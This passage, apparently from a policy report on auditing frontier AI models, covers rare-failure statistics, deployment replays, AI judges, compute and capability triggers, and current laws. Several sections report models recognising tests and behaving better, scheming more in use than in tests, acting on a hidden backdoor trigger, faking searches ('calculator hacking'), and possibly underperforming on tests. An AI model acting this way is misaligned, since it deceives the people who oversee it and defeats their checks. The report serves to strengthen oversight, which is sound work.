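Suppose a model fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent. It then passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)^n, the same formula as for false segments. To find the highest failure rate that the auditor can't yet rule out with 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

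p ≈ 3/n

By the *rule of three* in statistics, an auditor who runs 10,000 tests without a failure can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.03%. A model just below that limit would fail almost 300,000 times in a billion uses. The true rate may be far lower, but 10,000 tests can't show that.

The number of tests an auditor needs therefore depends on how much people will use the model:

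clean tests needed = 3 × expected uses ÷ acceptable number of failures

| Expected uses | Tests if 100 failures are acceptable | Tests if one failure is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 30,000 | 3 million |
| 1 billion | 30 million | 3 billion |
| 1 trillion | 30 billion | 3 trillion |

Test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, while popular models process billions of requests a day. A frontier developer could afford to run short tests on that scale, since 3 billion would cost around $10 million at the price used earlier for re-running answers. For these tests, the bigger obstacle may be supplying 3 billion realistic prompts and recognising a failure among the answers. A test in which the model works on a task for hours costs far more to run.

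The tests also have to be independent. An auditor who runs the same 100 prompts 100 times each has 10,000 answers but has tried only 100 situations. If none of the 100 situations causes a failure, up to 3% of others still could.

### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Plain counting treats all clean answers alike, although some prompts come much closer to causing a failure than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this difference to predict failures that have not happened yet. For each prompt, they measure the probability that the model responds with the harmful behaviour. They then look at how the highest probability rises as they try more prompts. In their data it roughly follows

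−log p = C ÷ n^a

where p is the failure probability of the riskiest prompt among n, and C and a are constants that they estimate from the ten riskiest prompts in the test set.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts causes a failure with probability 10⁻⁷, and the riskiest of 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁵. The exponent has shrunk from 7 to 5, and the formula predicts that it will shrink by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The riskiest of 100,000 prompts would then cause a failure 0.3% of the time, and the riskiest of a million 1.5% of the time.

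Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts. They used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been much further off. About a third of the forecasts underestimated the risk, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

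In a second experiment, they varied the standing instructions that a business might give a model and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by five percentage points on average. But a model may act differently with real tools than it does in a quiz.

Jones and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000 and drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source. Real users, however, change their behaviour, because someone who wants a harmful answer learns from each refusal and ordinary users find new uses for a more capable model.

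### Making rare failures common

If failures are too rare to observe, an auditor can study a version of the model that fails more often and calculate back. Statisticians call this *importance sampling*. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, make the unsafe version by shifting the model's internal activations in a direction associated with harmful answers. They collect answers from it and give each harmful one the weight

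weight = probability under the real model ÷ probability under the unsafe version

Harmless answers get a weight of zero, and the average weight is the estimated failure rate. If half of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and the real model is 1,000 times less likely to give each of them, the real model's failure rate is one in 2,000.

On five small open models, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain counting. With 500 samples, it could estimate failure rates of about one in 10,000. The method works only if the unsafe version fails in the same ways as the original. It also requires the weights, so an auditor of a frontier model would have to run it in something like the sealed room.

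The same experiments show that a single harmless answer is weak evidence of safety. When Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B and took only its most probable answer, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful one. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% produced at least one. The risk also depends on how a request is worded. One request for ways to spread xenophobia had less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer from the model Phi-4, but a simple paraphrase had a 19% chance. However, risk estimates for a random 30% of all the paraphrases predicted the worst cases among the rest quite well.

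*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) aims to estimate the probability of even rarer failures, between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. It divides the path to a failure into stages and multiplies their probabilities. For example, a one-in-a-billion failure could be divided into nine stages, each with a one-in-ten chance that an auditor can measure with a modest sample. The method requires a score for how close an answer is to a failure.

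### Replaying real conversations

All these estimates apply only to the kind of prompts that the auditor tried. The best source of realistic prompts is what people actually ask. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI uses past conversations to test a new model:

1. Draw random conversations with an existing model and remove information that identifies the user.
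2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Let the new model write the next answer.
4. Have another model judge whether the answer is a failure, and count the failures.
5. After release, measure the real failure rate in the same way and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next, the replays predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, the rate forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000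 answers, and the real rate was 35.2.

Privacy limits what such a sample can cover. OpenAI used only conversations from people who allow it to learn from their data. It left out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from outside programs and its coding tool. The results therefore provide little evidence about how the model behaves when companies connect it to their own systems.

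Agents pose a further problem, because an untested model must not delete real files or send real messages during a replay. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's employees, another model simulated the tools' responses, using a copy of the code as it was at the time. A third model that tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones did no better than guessing.

An outside auditor usually can't see private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) instead used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication. The predicted failure rates were off by a factor of about three on average. For six kinds of failure that mostly concern agents, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. By the rule of three, even a perfect sample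 of this size could miss a failure that occurs in 0.003% of conversations.

Alternatively, the auditor could draw private conversations from records that the developer has already committed to, and replay them in a sealed room that releases only the counts. This would prevent the developer from choosing only harmless conversations, and it would protect users' privacy. Nobody has tried this combination.

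Replays of past use also provide little evidence about new problems. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt objects that sampling random interactions doesn't help auditors anticipate problems before they happen. Developers can partly address this by running replays before release, and Williams and colleagues found that replays would have revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 in time. But that failure was fairly common. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million, but would happen about 100 times in a billion conversations.

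### When the judge is wrong

Nobody can read millions of answers, so auditors rely on AI judges, which make mistakes. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how the share of answers that a judge flags depends on its errors:

flagged share = f + (c − f) × true failure rate

Here c is the share of real failures that the judge catches, and f is the share of good answers that it flags by mistake. A judge with c = 90% and f = 1% flags about 100 out of 10,000 answers from a perfect model, and about 103 from a model that fails 0.03% of the time. Chance alone moves the count by about ten either way, so the auditor can't tell the two models apart.

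Feng and colleagues have people label a small set of answers, use the labels to estimate c and f, and set a stricter limit to allow for uncertainty in both estimates. This works well for common failures. In one of their comparisons, the auditor has 100 human labels and 10,000 judged answers, and wants to know whether the failure rate is below 25%. For rare failures, people would have to review every flagged answer.

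Human review removes the false alarms but can't recover the failures the judge missed. If the judge catches only half of them, 10,000 clean tests show that the failure rate is below 0.06%, rather than below 0.03%. Measuring how many it misses is hard, because 100 random answers from a model that fails 0.03% of the time will almost certainly contain no failures. Angell and colleagues add that a capable enough model could cause harm in ways the judge doesn't recognise.

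### When the model recognises the test

A test reveals little if the model recognises it as a test and behaves better as a result. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish tests from real conversations. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three large developers did better than its predecessors. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of replayed ones.

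It is less clear whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In *SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous tasks when its written reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39% when it did not. But the effect was not systematic, and in one case the model noted that it was probably in a test and carried out the hazardous instruction anyway. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that found little effect. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Checking a model's reasoning for mentions of a test isn't enough, because what models learn about tests in training may make them behave more safely without mentioning one, as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation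 Awareness* (2026) notes.

More tests of the same kind don't solve this problem. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, prove that an average score can't reveal a difference between behaviour in tests and in use. In their example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, below the safety limit of 10%. If recognising the tests lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the model schemes 25% of the time in use. They recommend giving the model the same tasks in a setting that looks like a test and in one that looks like ordinary use, and reporting the difference in behaviour.

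In the worst case, a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, so only the unrecognised tests count. If it recognises 98.9% of 10,000 tests, 110 remain, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 2.7% on the rate of bad behaviour, instead of 0.03%. If the tests were replayed conversations, most would still count. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, tells Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it has no sign that anyone is checking, and this comparison supports his view.

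### Failures that need a trigger

Suppose someone has planted a backdoor that activates when a prompt contains a certain string of ten random letters. There are about 140 trillion such strings, so 3 billion ordinary prompts would almost certainly not include the trigger. Forecasting from the riskiest prompts also fails, because the risk doesn't rise gradually as prompts get closer to the trigger. Past conversations don't contain the string unless someone has already used it.

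The average failure rate of such a model could be practically zero, and the rule of three would correctly show that it is low. But someone who knows the string can make the model fail every time. No random sample of ordinary use measures how often the model fails when an attacker chooses the prompt, which is the relevant rate for deliberate attacks.

A clean sample can support a statement such as "in conversations like last month's, fewer than three answers in 10,000 fail in a way that our judge recognises". This assumes that the tested model is the one in service and that it doesn't behave better in tests. To find hidden behaviour, auditors have to search for prompts that trigger failures, or retrain a copy of the model to bring the behaviour out. Jones and colleagues point out that such searches can find failures too rare to matter, and can miss real ones if they cover the wrong prompts.

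## What should set the level of checking: compute, capability or use

Requiring every developer to pass every check described so far would be unaffordable for small firms and would not settle how thoroughly to check the largest models. Hatta would base the duties largely on what developers can afford, which would give the most capable models the lightest checks. Existing laws and proposals use other triggers: how much computing went into a model, what it can do, and how people use it.

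A developer should be able to tell before training whether a trigger applies, and somebody, preferably an outsider, must be able to measure the quantity it is based on. That quantity should rise with the danger, and a developer shouldn't be able to stay below the threshold while building something just as dangerous. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models, already includes some of these criteria. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, an official page on the law, the department must review the law's definitions by January 2027 and every year after that, aiming for definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify.

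### Counting operations

SB 53 and the EU AI Act both set thresholds based on the number of operations used in training. The EU Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that number or learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. SB 53 applies to models above 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

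A developer can estimate the number in advance with the rule of six operations per weight per token. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

That is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. Open-1B, the small model whose training anyone can replay, was trained with about 1/2,600 of the compute needed to reach the European threshold.

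At 40% of their top speed, 10,000 H100 chips would take about 29 days to perform 10²⁵ operations, and 100,000 chips would take the same time to perform 10²⁶. At $2 per chip-hour, the first run would cost about $14 million and the second about $140 million.

This makes compute a practical first filter. A developer must reserve thousands of chips long before the run starts, so it knows early whether the law will apply. Few universities or small firms will spend $140 million on one training run. Large-scale computing also leaves physical evidence in chips and electricity use, and an auditor may one day be able to ask for cryptographic proof that a run stayed below a limit.

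*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place duties only on developers. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that failed, would also have covered companies that rent out computing. Without those companies' records, a regulator has little to compare with the developer's own count of the computing it used.

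The two laws also count computing differently. SB 53 includes the original training run and later changes such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The EU Act's recitals also include the computing used to generate synthetic training data. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10²⁵ operations to generate synthetic data with a large model, and 5 × 10²⁵ to train a smaller model on it. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, but SB 53's definition doesn't mention synthetic data, so the developer could argue that only the 5 × 10²⁵ count.

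### Capable models below the threshold

The best evidence against relying on compute alone comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), published on 4 December 2026 by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. He reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that some of these advanced the frontier. He attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms. Public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high, which suggests that outsiders can't measure compute as well as supporters of a compute trigger hoped.

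These models stay below SB 53's threshold even with its broad way of counting compute. The figure already includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification reported by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained even one larger model, but the law's definition of a frontier model would not cover the smaller ones. backslashN argues that smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be enough to train dangerous models, which is bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters.

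In a reply, the commenter Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" allows exceptions, and that the strongest Claude models may well have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5 may have taken 3 × 10²⁶, and that newer methods could produce an equally strong model with a third of that. If so, the threshold still covers the strongest model of its generation, but would only just cover an equally strong one made with the newer methods.

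A fixed threshold therefore weakens over time. If a model takes C operations today and methods become g times as efficient each year, an equally capable model will take

C ÷ gᵗ

operations after t years. With g = 3, a model that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations now would take 10²⁶ after one year and about 1.1 × 10²⁵ after three. Legislators could lower the threshold by the same factor each year, but after five years it would have fallen from 10²⁶ to about 4 × 10²³. A run of that size costs around $600,000 at the price used above, so the law would start to cover university projects.

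The revenue test has a different gap, because a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but nothing to sell would escape the duties for large developers, however dangerous its model. California's legislators widened this gap when they raised the revenue limit from $100 million to $500 million, a change recorded in a legislative committee's *SB 53 APCP analysis* (2025).

Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Much of it goes into experiments and practice answers, so a company's total compute may be a better trigger for checks than the size of any single run. A company that trained ten models with 5 × 10²⁵ operations each would stay below SB 53's threshold every time, but use five times the threshold in total. The company-wide accounts that Dean and Larsen propose could provide that total.

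### Measuring how well the model predicts text

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using *pretraining loss*, a measure between compute and capability. It measures how badly a model predicts text after its initial training, before reinforcement learning. Each company would commit not to go below a certain loss until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached an agreed milestone.

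Loss measures the result of training instead of the effort, so a developer can't get around a limit by finding a more efficient method. It is also available earlier than tests of the finished model, and researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after its initial training. But it leaves out everything the model learns afterwards. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) summarises the figures that Kaplan published in response:

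| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnet models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnet models | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnet models | 140 |
| GPT-4.5 | Better than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Worse than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

The research organisation METR estimates that loss in OpenAI's models has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, but measured capability has not sped up to match. Researchers don't yet agree on why.

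An auditor would have to measure every company's models on the same text, because each company currently uses its own text. Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which might introduce new safety problems. The sampled re-runs have not yet covered reinforcement learning.

### Testing for specific dangers

A capability trigger applies when a model can do something dangerous, however it learned to do it. Some developers name such abilities in advance. A technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a model that could help people with basic technical backgrounds create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To test for this, a developer can ask novices to work through a simulation of the main steps, some with the model and some without, and compare how often each group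 succeeds.

Such trials need many participants. Suppose 20% of the novices succeed without the model and 35% with it. With 40 people in each group, the margin of error on the 15-point difference is about 19 points, so the model may not have helped. With 400 in each group, the margin is about 6 points, but the developer has to find 800 novices for every new model.

Tests for specific dangers track risk more closely than any other trigger. They could flag a specialised biology model even if it writes poor essays and can't program. But they only cover dangers that somebody has thought of beforehand.

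### One score for everything

A law could require stricter checks for models that score above a certain level on a general capability index, without listing specific dangers. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, for example, combines many benchmarks into one scale so that researchers can compare models over time.

The scores are imprecise, however. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Gemini 3 Pro scores 154.0, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If the legal limit were 155, nobody could say with confidence which side the model was on. The interval is almost seven points wide. On Anthropic's version of the index, the frontier was rising by about 15.5 points a year until early 2026, and at that rate a seven-point rise takes more than five months.

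A developer could exploit this uncertainty. If the error is typically two points, a model whose true score is one point above the limit has a 31% chance of scoring below it. If the developer could repeat the test five times with independent errors and report only the lowest score, the chance of reporting a score below the limit would be 84%. Regulators could avoid this by using the upper end of the interval, which would put Gemini 3 Pro above a limit of 155, but some models whose true scores are below the limit would then face the stricter checks too.

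Lewis (2026) raises a deeper objection in *General capability*, arguing that no measure of AI capability has equal steps. One more point on an index doesn't always mean the same improvement, whereas one more degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature. This is a serious problem for a rule that adds a fixed number of checks for every ten points. It matters less for a single limit, because the index only has to put models in the right order.

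Developers may also use different versions of the same index. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* explains that Anthropic's version includes internal benchmarks, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Outsiders can't recalculate a score based on secret tests. But if the tests are public, a developer can train on them, or train the model to fail them. An auditor could avoid both problems by keeping some tests secret from the developer.

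At present, companies want high scores because they attract customers. If high scores also led to more inspections, companies would have a reason to test their models poorly, for instance by giving them too little time or inadequate tools. The auditor therefore has to run the tests itself or supervise them closely. A model might also perform below its ability when it detects a test.

### Results that come too late

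Nobody can test a model before training begins. Developers can test checkpoints during training, but capability sometimes jumps. Forecasting AI Futures estimated from a graph that Anthropic's best score rose by about eight points between the releases of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Claude Mythos Preview in April, a gain that would previously have taken around six months. A regulator that updated its list of covered models once a year could easily miss such a jump.

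The delay is a particular problem for sampled re-runs, because a developer that learns only after training that its model needs an audit may already have deleted or altered the checkpoints. The duty to keep and seal records therefore has to begin before training, when compute is the only trigger anyone can measure reliably. Sealing and storing records costs little compared with a large training run, so the threshold for record-keeping can be much lower than the threshold for the audit.

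Some capabilities are hard to measure even afterwards. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at the company. Anthropic gave METR unusually broad access but, as the report discloses, removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. A law that required stricter checks once AI doubled the speed of research would depend on judgements like these.

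According to Radar Digital's summary, Anthropic proposes combining measures of the finished model's abilities, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much AI contributes to building new systems. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company also plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations about the same access as its own risk assessment teams.

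### Where and how people use the model

Public release is the simplest use-based trigger for checking, because everyone can see it. But a model can be dangerous before release, for example by helping to build its successor or escaping from a test environment. In Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, an unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could replace the company's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz (2026) suggests in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic may have withheld Model 2 because it is specialised for internal tasks, or because it is too capable or dangerous to release. A rule that applied only at release would not cover Model 2 in either case.

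Internal use is harder to observe and to define. Researchers use every model to some extent during development, so a rule needs a starting point, such as the first time the model can change the company's code without approval. SB 53 doesn't set a starting point, but it provides for developers to send the state periodic summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't take them back, and anyone can remove the safeguards. Checks on how the model behaves therefore have to come before publication. Other checks become easier, because anyone can re-run the model to check its answers. But the developer can't count the users, because they may run the model on their own machines.

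The number of users matters most for tests of behaviour, because a more widely used model needs more clean tests. It has little bearing on how many training segments an auditor should re-run, since a planted backdoor might need only one user. The EU Act lists user numbers among several grounds for designating a model, and presumes a large market impact once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A developer could keep its own count low by selling through resellers.

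Critical sectors need their own trigger for checks, because a small model that controls a power grid can do more harm than a large one that writes advertisements. The EU AI Act sets separate duties for AI systems in high-risk areas such as critical infrastructure. The developer of a general-purpose model often doesn't know which customers use it in these areas, so the customer may have to ask for the checks.

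| Trigger | Known before training? | Measurable? | Tracks risk? | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Yes, if the records are complete | Loosely, and less each year | Use better methods, or training data written by a larger model |
| Pretraining loss | As a forecast | Yes, on shared text | Misses later training | Shift effort to reinforcement learning |
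| Dangerous abilities | No | With large errors | Closely, for known dangers | Test half-heartedly |
| General index | As a forecast | To within a few points | Loosely | Test half-heartedly, or repeat the test |
| Use | Only the plans | Partly | Shows exposure, not ability | Keep the model internal, or sell through resellers |

No trigger passes all four tests, so a sensible rule would use different ones at different times. It can base the duty to seal training records on compute, then base how much of the record an auditor opens on the model's capability, and how many answers and tasks are sampled on its use. Capability and use should also each trigger checks on their own, so that a dangerous model trained with little compute still gets tested.

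### What current rules require

None of the current laws requires an auditor to re-run a sample of a frontier model's training, nor do any of the bills, based on how their sponsors and reporters describe them.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a report on each new frontier model and a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It sets no particular standards for these documents. Developers have to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage the risks, in the words of a California State Assembly analysis. They must also describe what part outside evaluators played, but the law doesn't require them to hire any. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement, according to the *SB 53 APCP analysis*.

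The law firm Steptoe notes in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* that a false report can lead to a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Under the deterrence condition from the section on sample sizes, only a detection probability above 98% would deter a developer that gained $50 million from a single violation. The deterrent would be stronger if the developer also faced penalties for other violations or lost customers.

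The law's supporters call this approach "trust but verify", a phrase from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), explains that the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies get the power to verify what the companies tell them. The report argues that California should strengthen its capacity to do so. "Verify" here mostly means checking claims about risks and safety practices, which a regulator could do without repeating any of the training. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also describes as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

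California has since passed two laws on auditors. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. Neither law yet requires anyone to undergo an audit (de Boer, *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*), and the register doesn't have to be fully running until January 2029. On 18 November 2026, the state recommended mandatory independent testing and verification "through all stages of model training, development, and deployment". The announcement (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026) doesn't specify a method. Sampled re-runs would fit the wording, but legislators would first have to turn the recommendation into law.

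In the EU, developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. They can sign a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories commit to having independent evaluators test their models unless, for example, the model is about as safe as one that has already passed or they can't find a qualified evaluator. The EU's AI Office can request documents and evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. Signatories don't commit to sealing their training records or letting anyone re-run them.

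Three bills in the US Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main requirement | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Law | Published safety framework and reports | The developer, with limited verification by the state |
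| EU AI Act and code of practice | Law; the code is voluntary | Risk assessment and model tests | The developer, outside evaluators and the AI Office |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Federal safety standards, with tests before internal or external use | Government evaluators inside companies |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Approval before release | Independent verification organisations |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations |

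The original version of the FRONTIER Act, from July 2026, tied its requirements to the developer's size and included independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

Sampled training checks would be more useful under the SAFE AI Act than under the other two. The Act would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, or limit the "inputs to the development of frontier models", which could include compute. Someone would have to verify that companies kept to those limits. But Hashim and colleagues note that most of the measures would take effect only 18 months after the bill became law.

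The first new audits may come sooner, from a voluntary agreement. In early December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. They also promised a timetable for technical safety controls by that date and minimum internal standards for those controls by the end of January. The audits have no completion deadline, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The published commitment is only to hire an auditor, so each company can negotiate what its auditor may see, and each company pays for its own audit. To re-run part of a later training run, an auditor would need the company's agreement before that run began, so that the company would seal its records in time.

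## A schedule of checks that rises with the stakes

After legislators decide which models need an audit, they still have to decide how thorough each audit should be. The auditor can look for smaller violations and aim for a higher chance of finding them. It can also examine more kinds of records, get deeper access to the company and check more often. The response to a failed check can also be faster. Nuclear inspectors and industrial buyers have adjusted their inspections in these ways for decades.

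### How nuclear inspectors set their sample sizes

Nuclear inspectors plan their checks around a *significant quantity*, the IAEA's term for roughly the amount of material from which somebody might be able to make a bomb. It is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, and 75 kg of uranium-235 for low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment first. Inspectors choose samples that give them a set chance of noticing if that much has gone missing. According to NPEC's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the agency's advisers worked on such goals for several years before submitting their first numbers in 1977. They needed numbers for the quantity, the detection time, the detection probability and the rate of false alarms.

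The faster a country could turn nuclear material into bomb components, the more often inspectors need to check it. The IAEA estimates that this takes 7 to 10 days from plutonium metal, one to three months from spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months from low-enriched uranium.

The agency can also relax its checks at some facilities, but only after concluding that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use. That requires finding no sign of undeclared material or activities, so a run of clean samples is not enough. An AI auditor should be equally reluctant to sample less just because the declared records are in order.

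Inspectors usually plan their samples for each type of material separately, and Bevill and colleagues show how a thief could exploit this. Their example, which uses invented but realistic numbers, is an enrichment plant with 1,800 cylinders of depleted, natural and enriched uranium. The thief's best strategy is to empty one enriched cylinder almost completely and take the rest from depleted ones, which gives inspectors an 11.2% chance of detecting the theft. By the same formulas, that chance would be at least 13% if the thief took everything from one type of cylinder. A developer could likewise put some false segments into initial training and others into reinforcement learning. An auditor with a separate target for each stage should therefore also calculate the chance of catching a violation spread over both.

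*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses 24 of the agency's tools for possible use on AI. The significant quantity is hard to transfer because the amount of plutonium in a bomb depends mostly on physics, while the computation needed for a given capability falls every year. Some violations also fit into a single segment. Copying weights, unlike stealing plutonium, leaves nothing missing from the store. A finished model also needs no conversion before it can be used, so an auditor has only until the end of the run to catch a developer secretly training a forbidden model.

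Inspectors can usually measure the same plutonium again next year, whereas a developer may have deleted its checkpoints by then. Spent fuel is also hard to measure again once it is in dry storage casks, so inspectors verify it with a high detection probability before it is loaded. An AI auditor would have to draw its sample before the developer deletes anything.

### How buyers tighten and relax inspection

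During the Second World War, the US military needed a way to inspect munitions without checking every item. Its system became the basis for an international standard, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026). The buyer checks a random sample from each batch and accepts the batch if the sample contains no more than a set number of defective items. Inspection is stricter or looser depending on the supplier's record.

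Under SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*, the buyer starts with normal inspection and switches to tightened inspection as soon as two of the last five batches have failed. The buyer returns to normal inspection after five passes in a row. If five batches fail under tightened inspection, the buyer stops accepting batches on the basis of samples. Good suppliers can earn reduced inspection but lose it as soon as one batch fails.

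The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* works through an example with batches of 1,201 to 3,200 items and a quality limit of 1.5% defective. The last column adds the chance that a much worse batch passes:

| Inspection | Items checked | Defective items allowed | Chance that a batch with 5% defective items passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tightened | 125 | 3 | 12% |
| Normal | 125 | 5 | 40% |
| Reduced | 50 | 3 | 76% |

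In this example, a supplier can move to reduced inspection after ten consecutive batches pass comfortably. The 2026 edition also lets buyers skip inspecting randomly chosen batches from qualified suppliers.

ISO intends these rules for a continuing series of batches from one producer using one process. A frontier developer completes few large training runs and changes its methods between them. At two runs a year, ten good results would take five years. A companion standard for isolated batches, which has no switching rules, is closer to the audit of a single training run. According to BSI's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes*, it starts from a quality level that the buyer wants protection against and usually keeps the chance of accepting a batch of that quality below 10%. If 10% of the segments are false, 22 checks would meet that standard, because the chance that they all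 miss the false segments is 0.9²², or 9.8%.

A good record is also weaker evidence against deliberate cheating than against a supplier's carelessness, because a developer could train nine models honestly to earn reduced inspection and then cheat on the tenth. An auditor can sensibly tighten its checks after a failure, but it should not relax them for a developer's most capable model just because earlier models passed.

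### Four levels of assurance

The size of the sample matters little if the developer decides what the auditor may see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ mainly in how much access the auditor has and how much it must rely on the company's own claims.

An AAL-1 audit examines one system for a few weeks. The auditor sends requests to several versions of the model, can turn safety filters on and off, and sees a limited amount of internal information. The auditor might report finding no evidence within three weeks that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The auditor can't tell whether staff follow the company's written policies, or whether the company has another model that it didn't mention.

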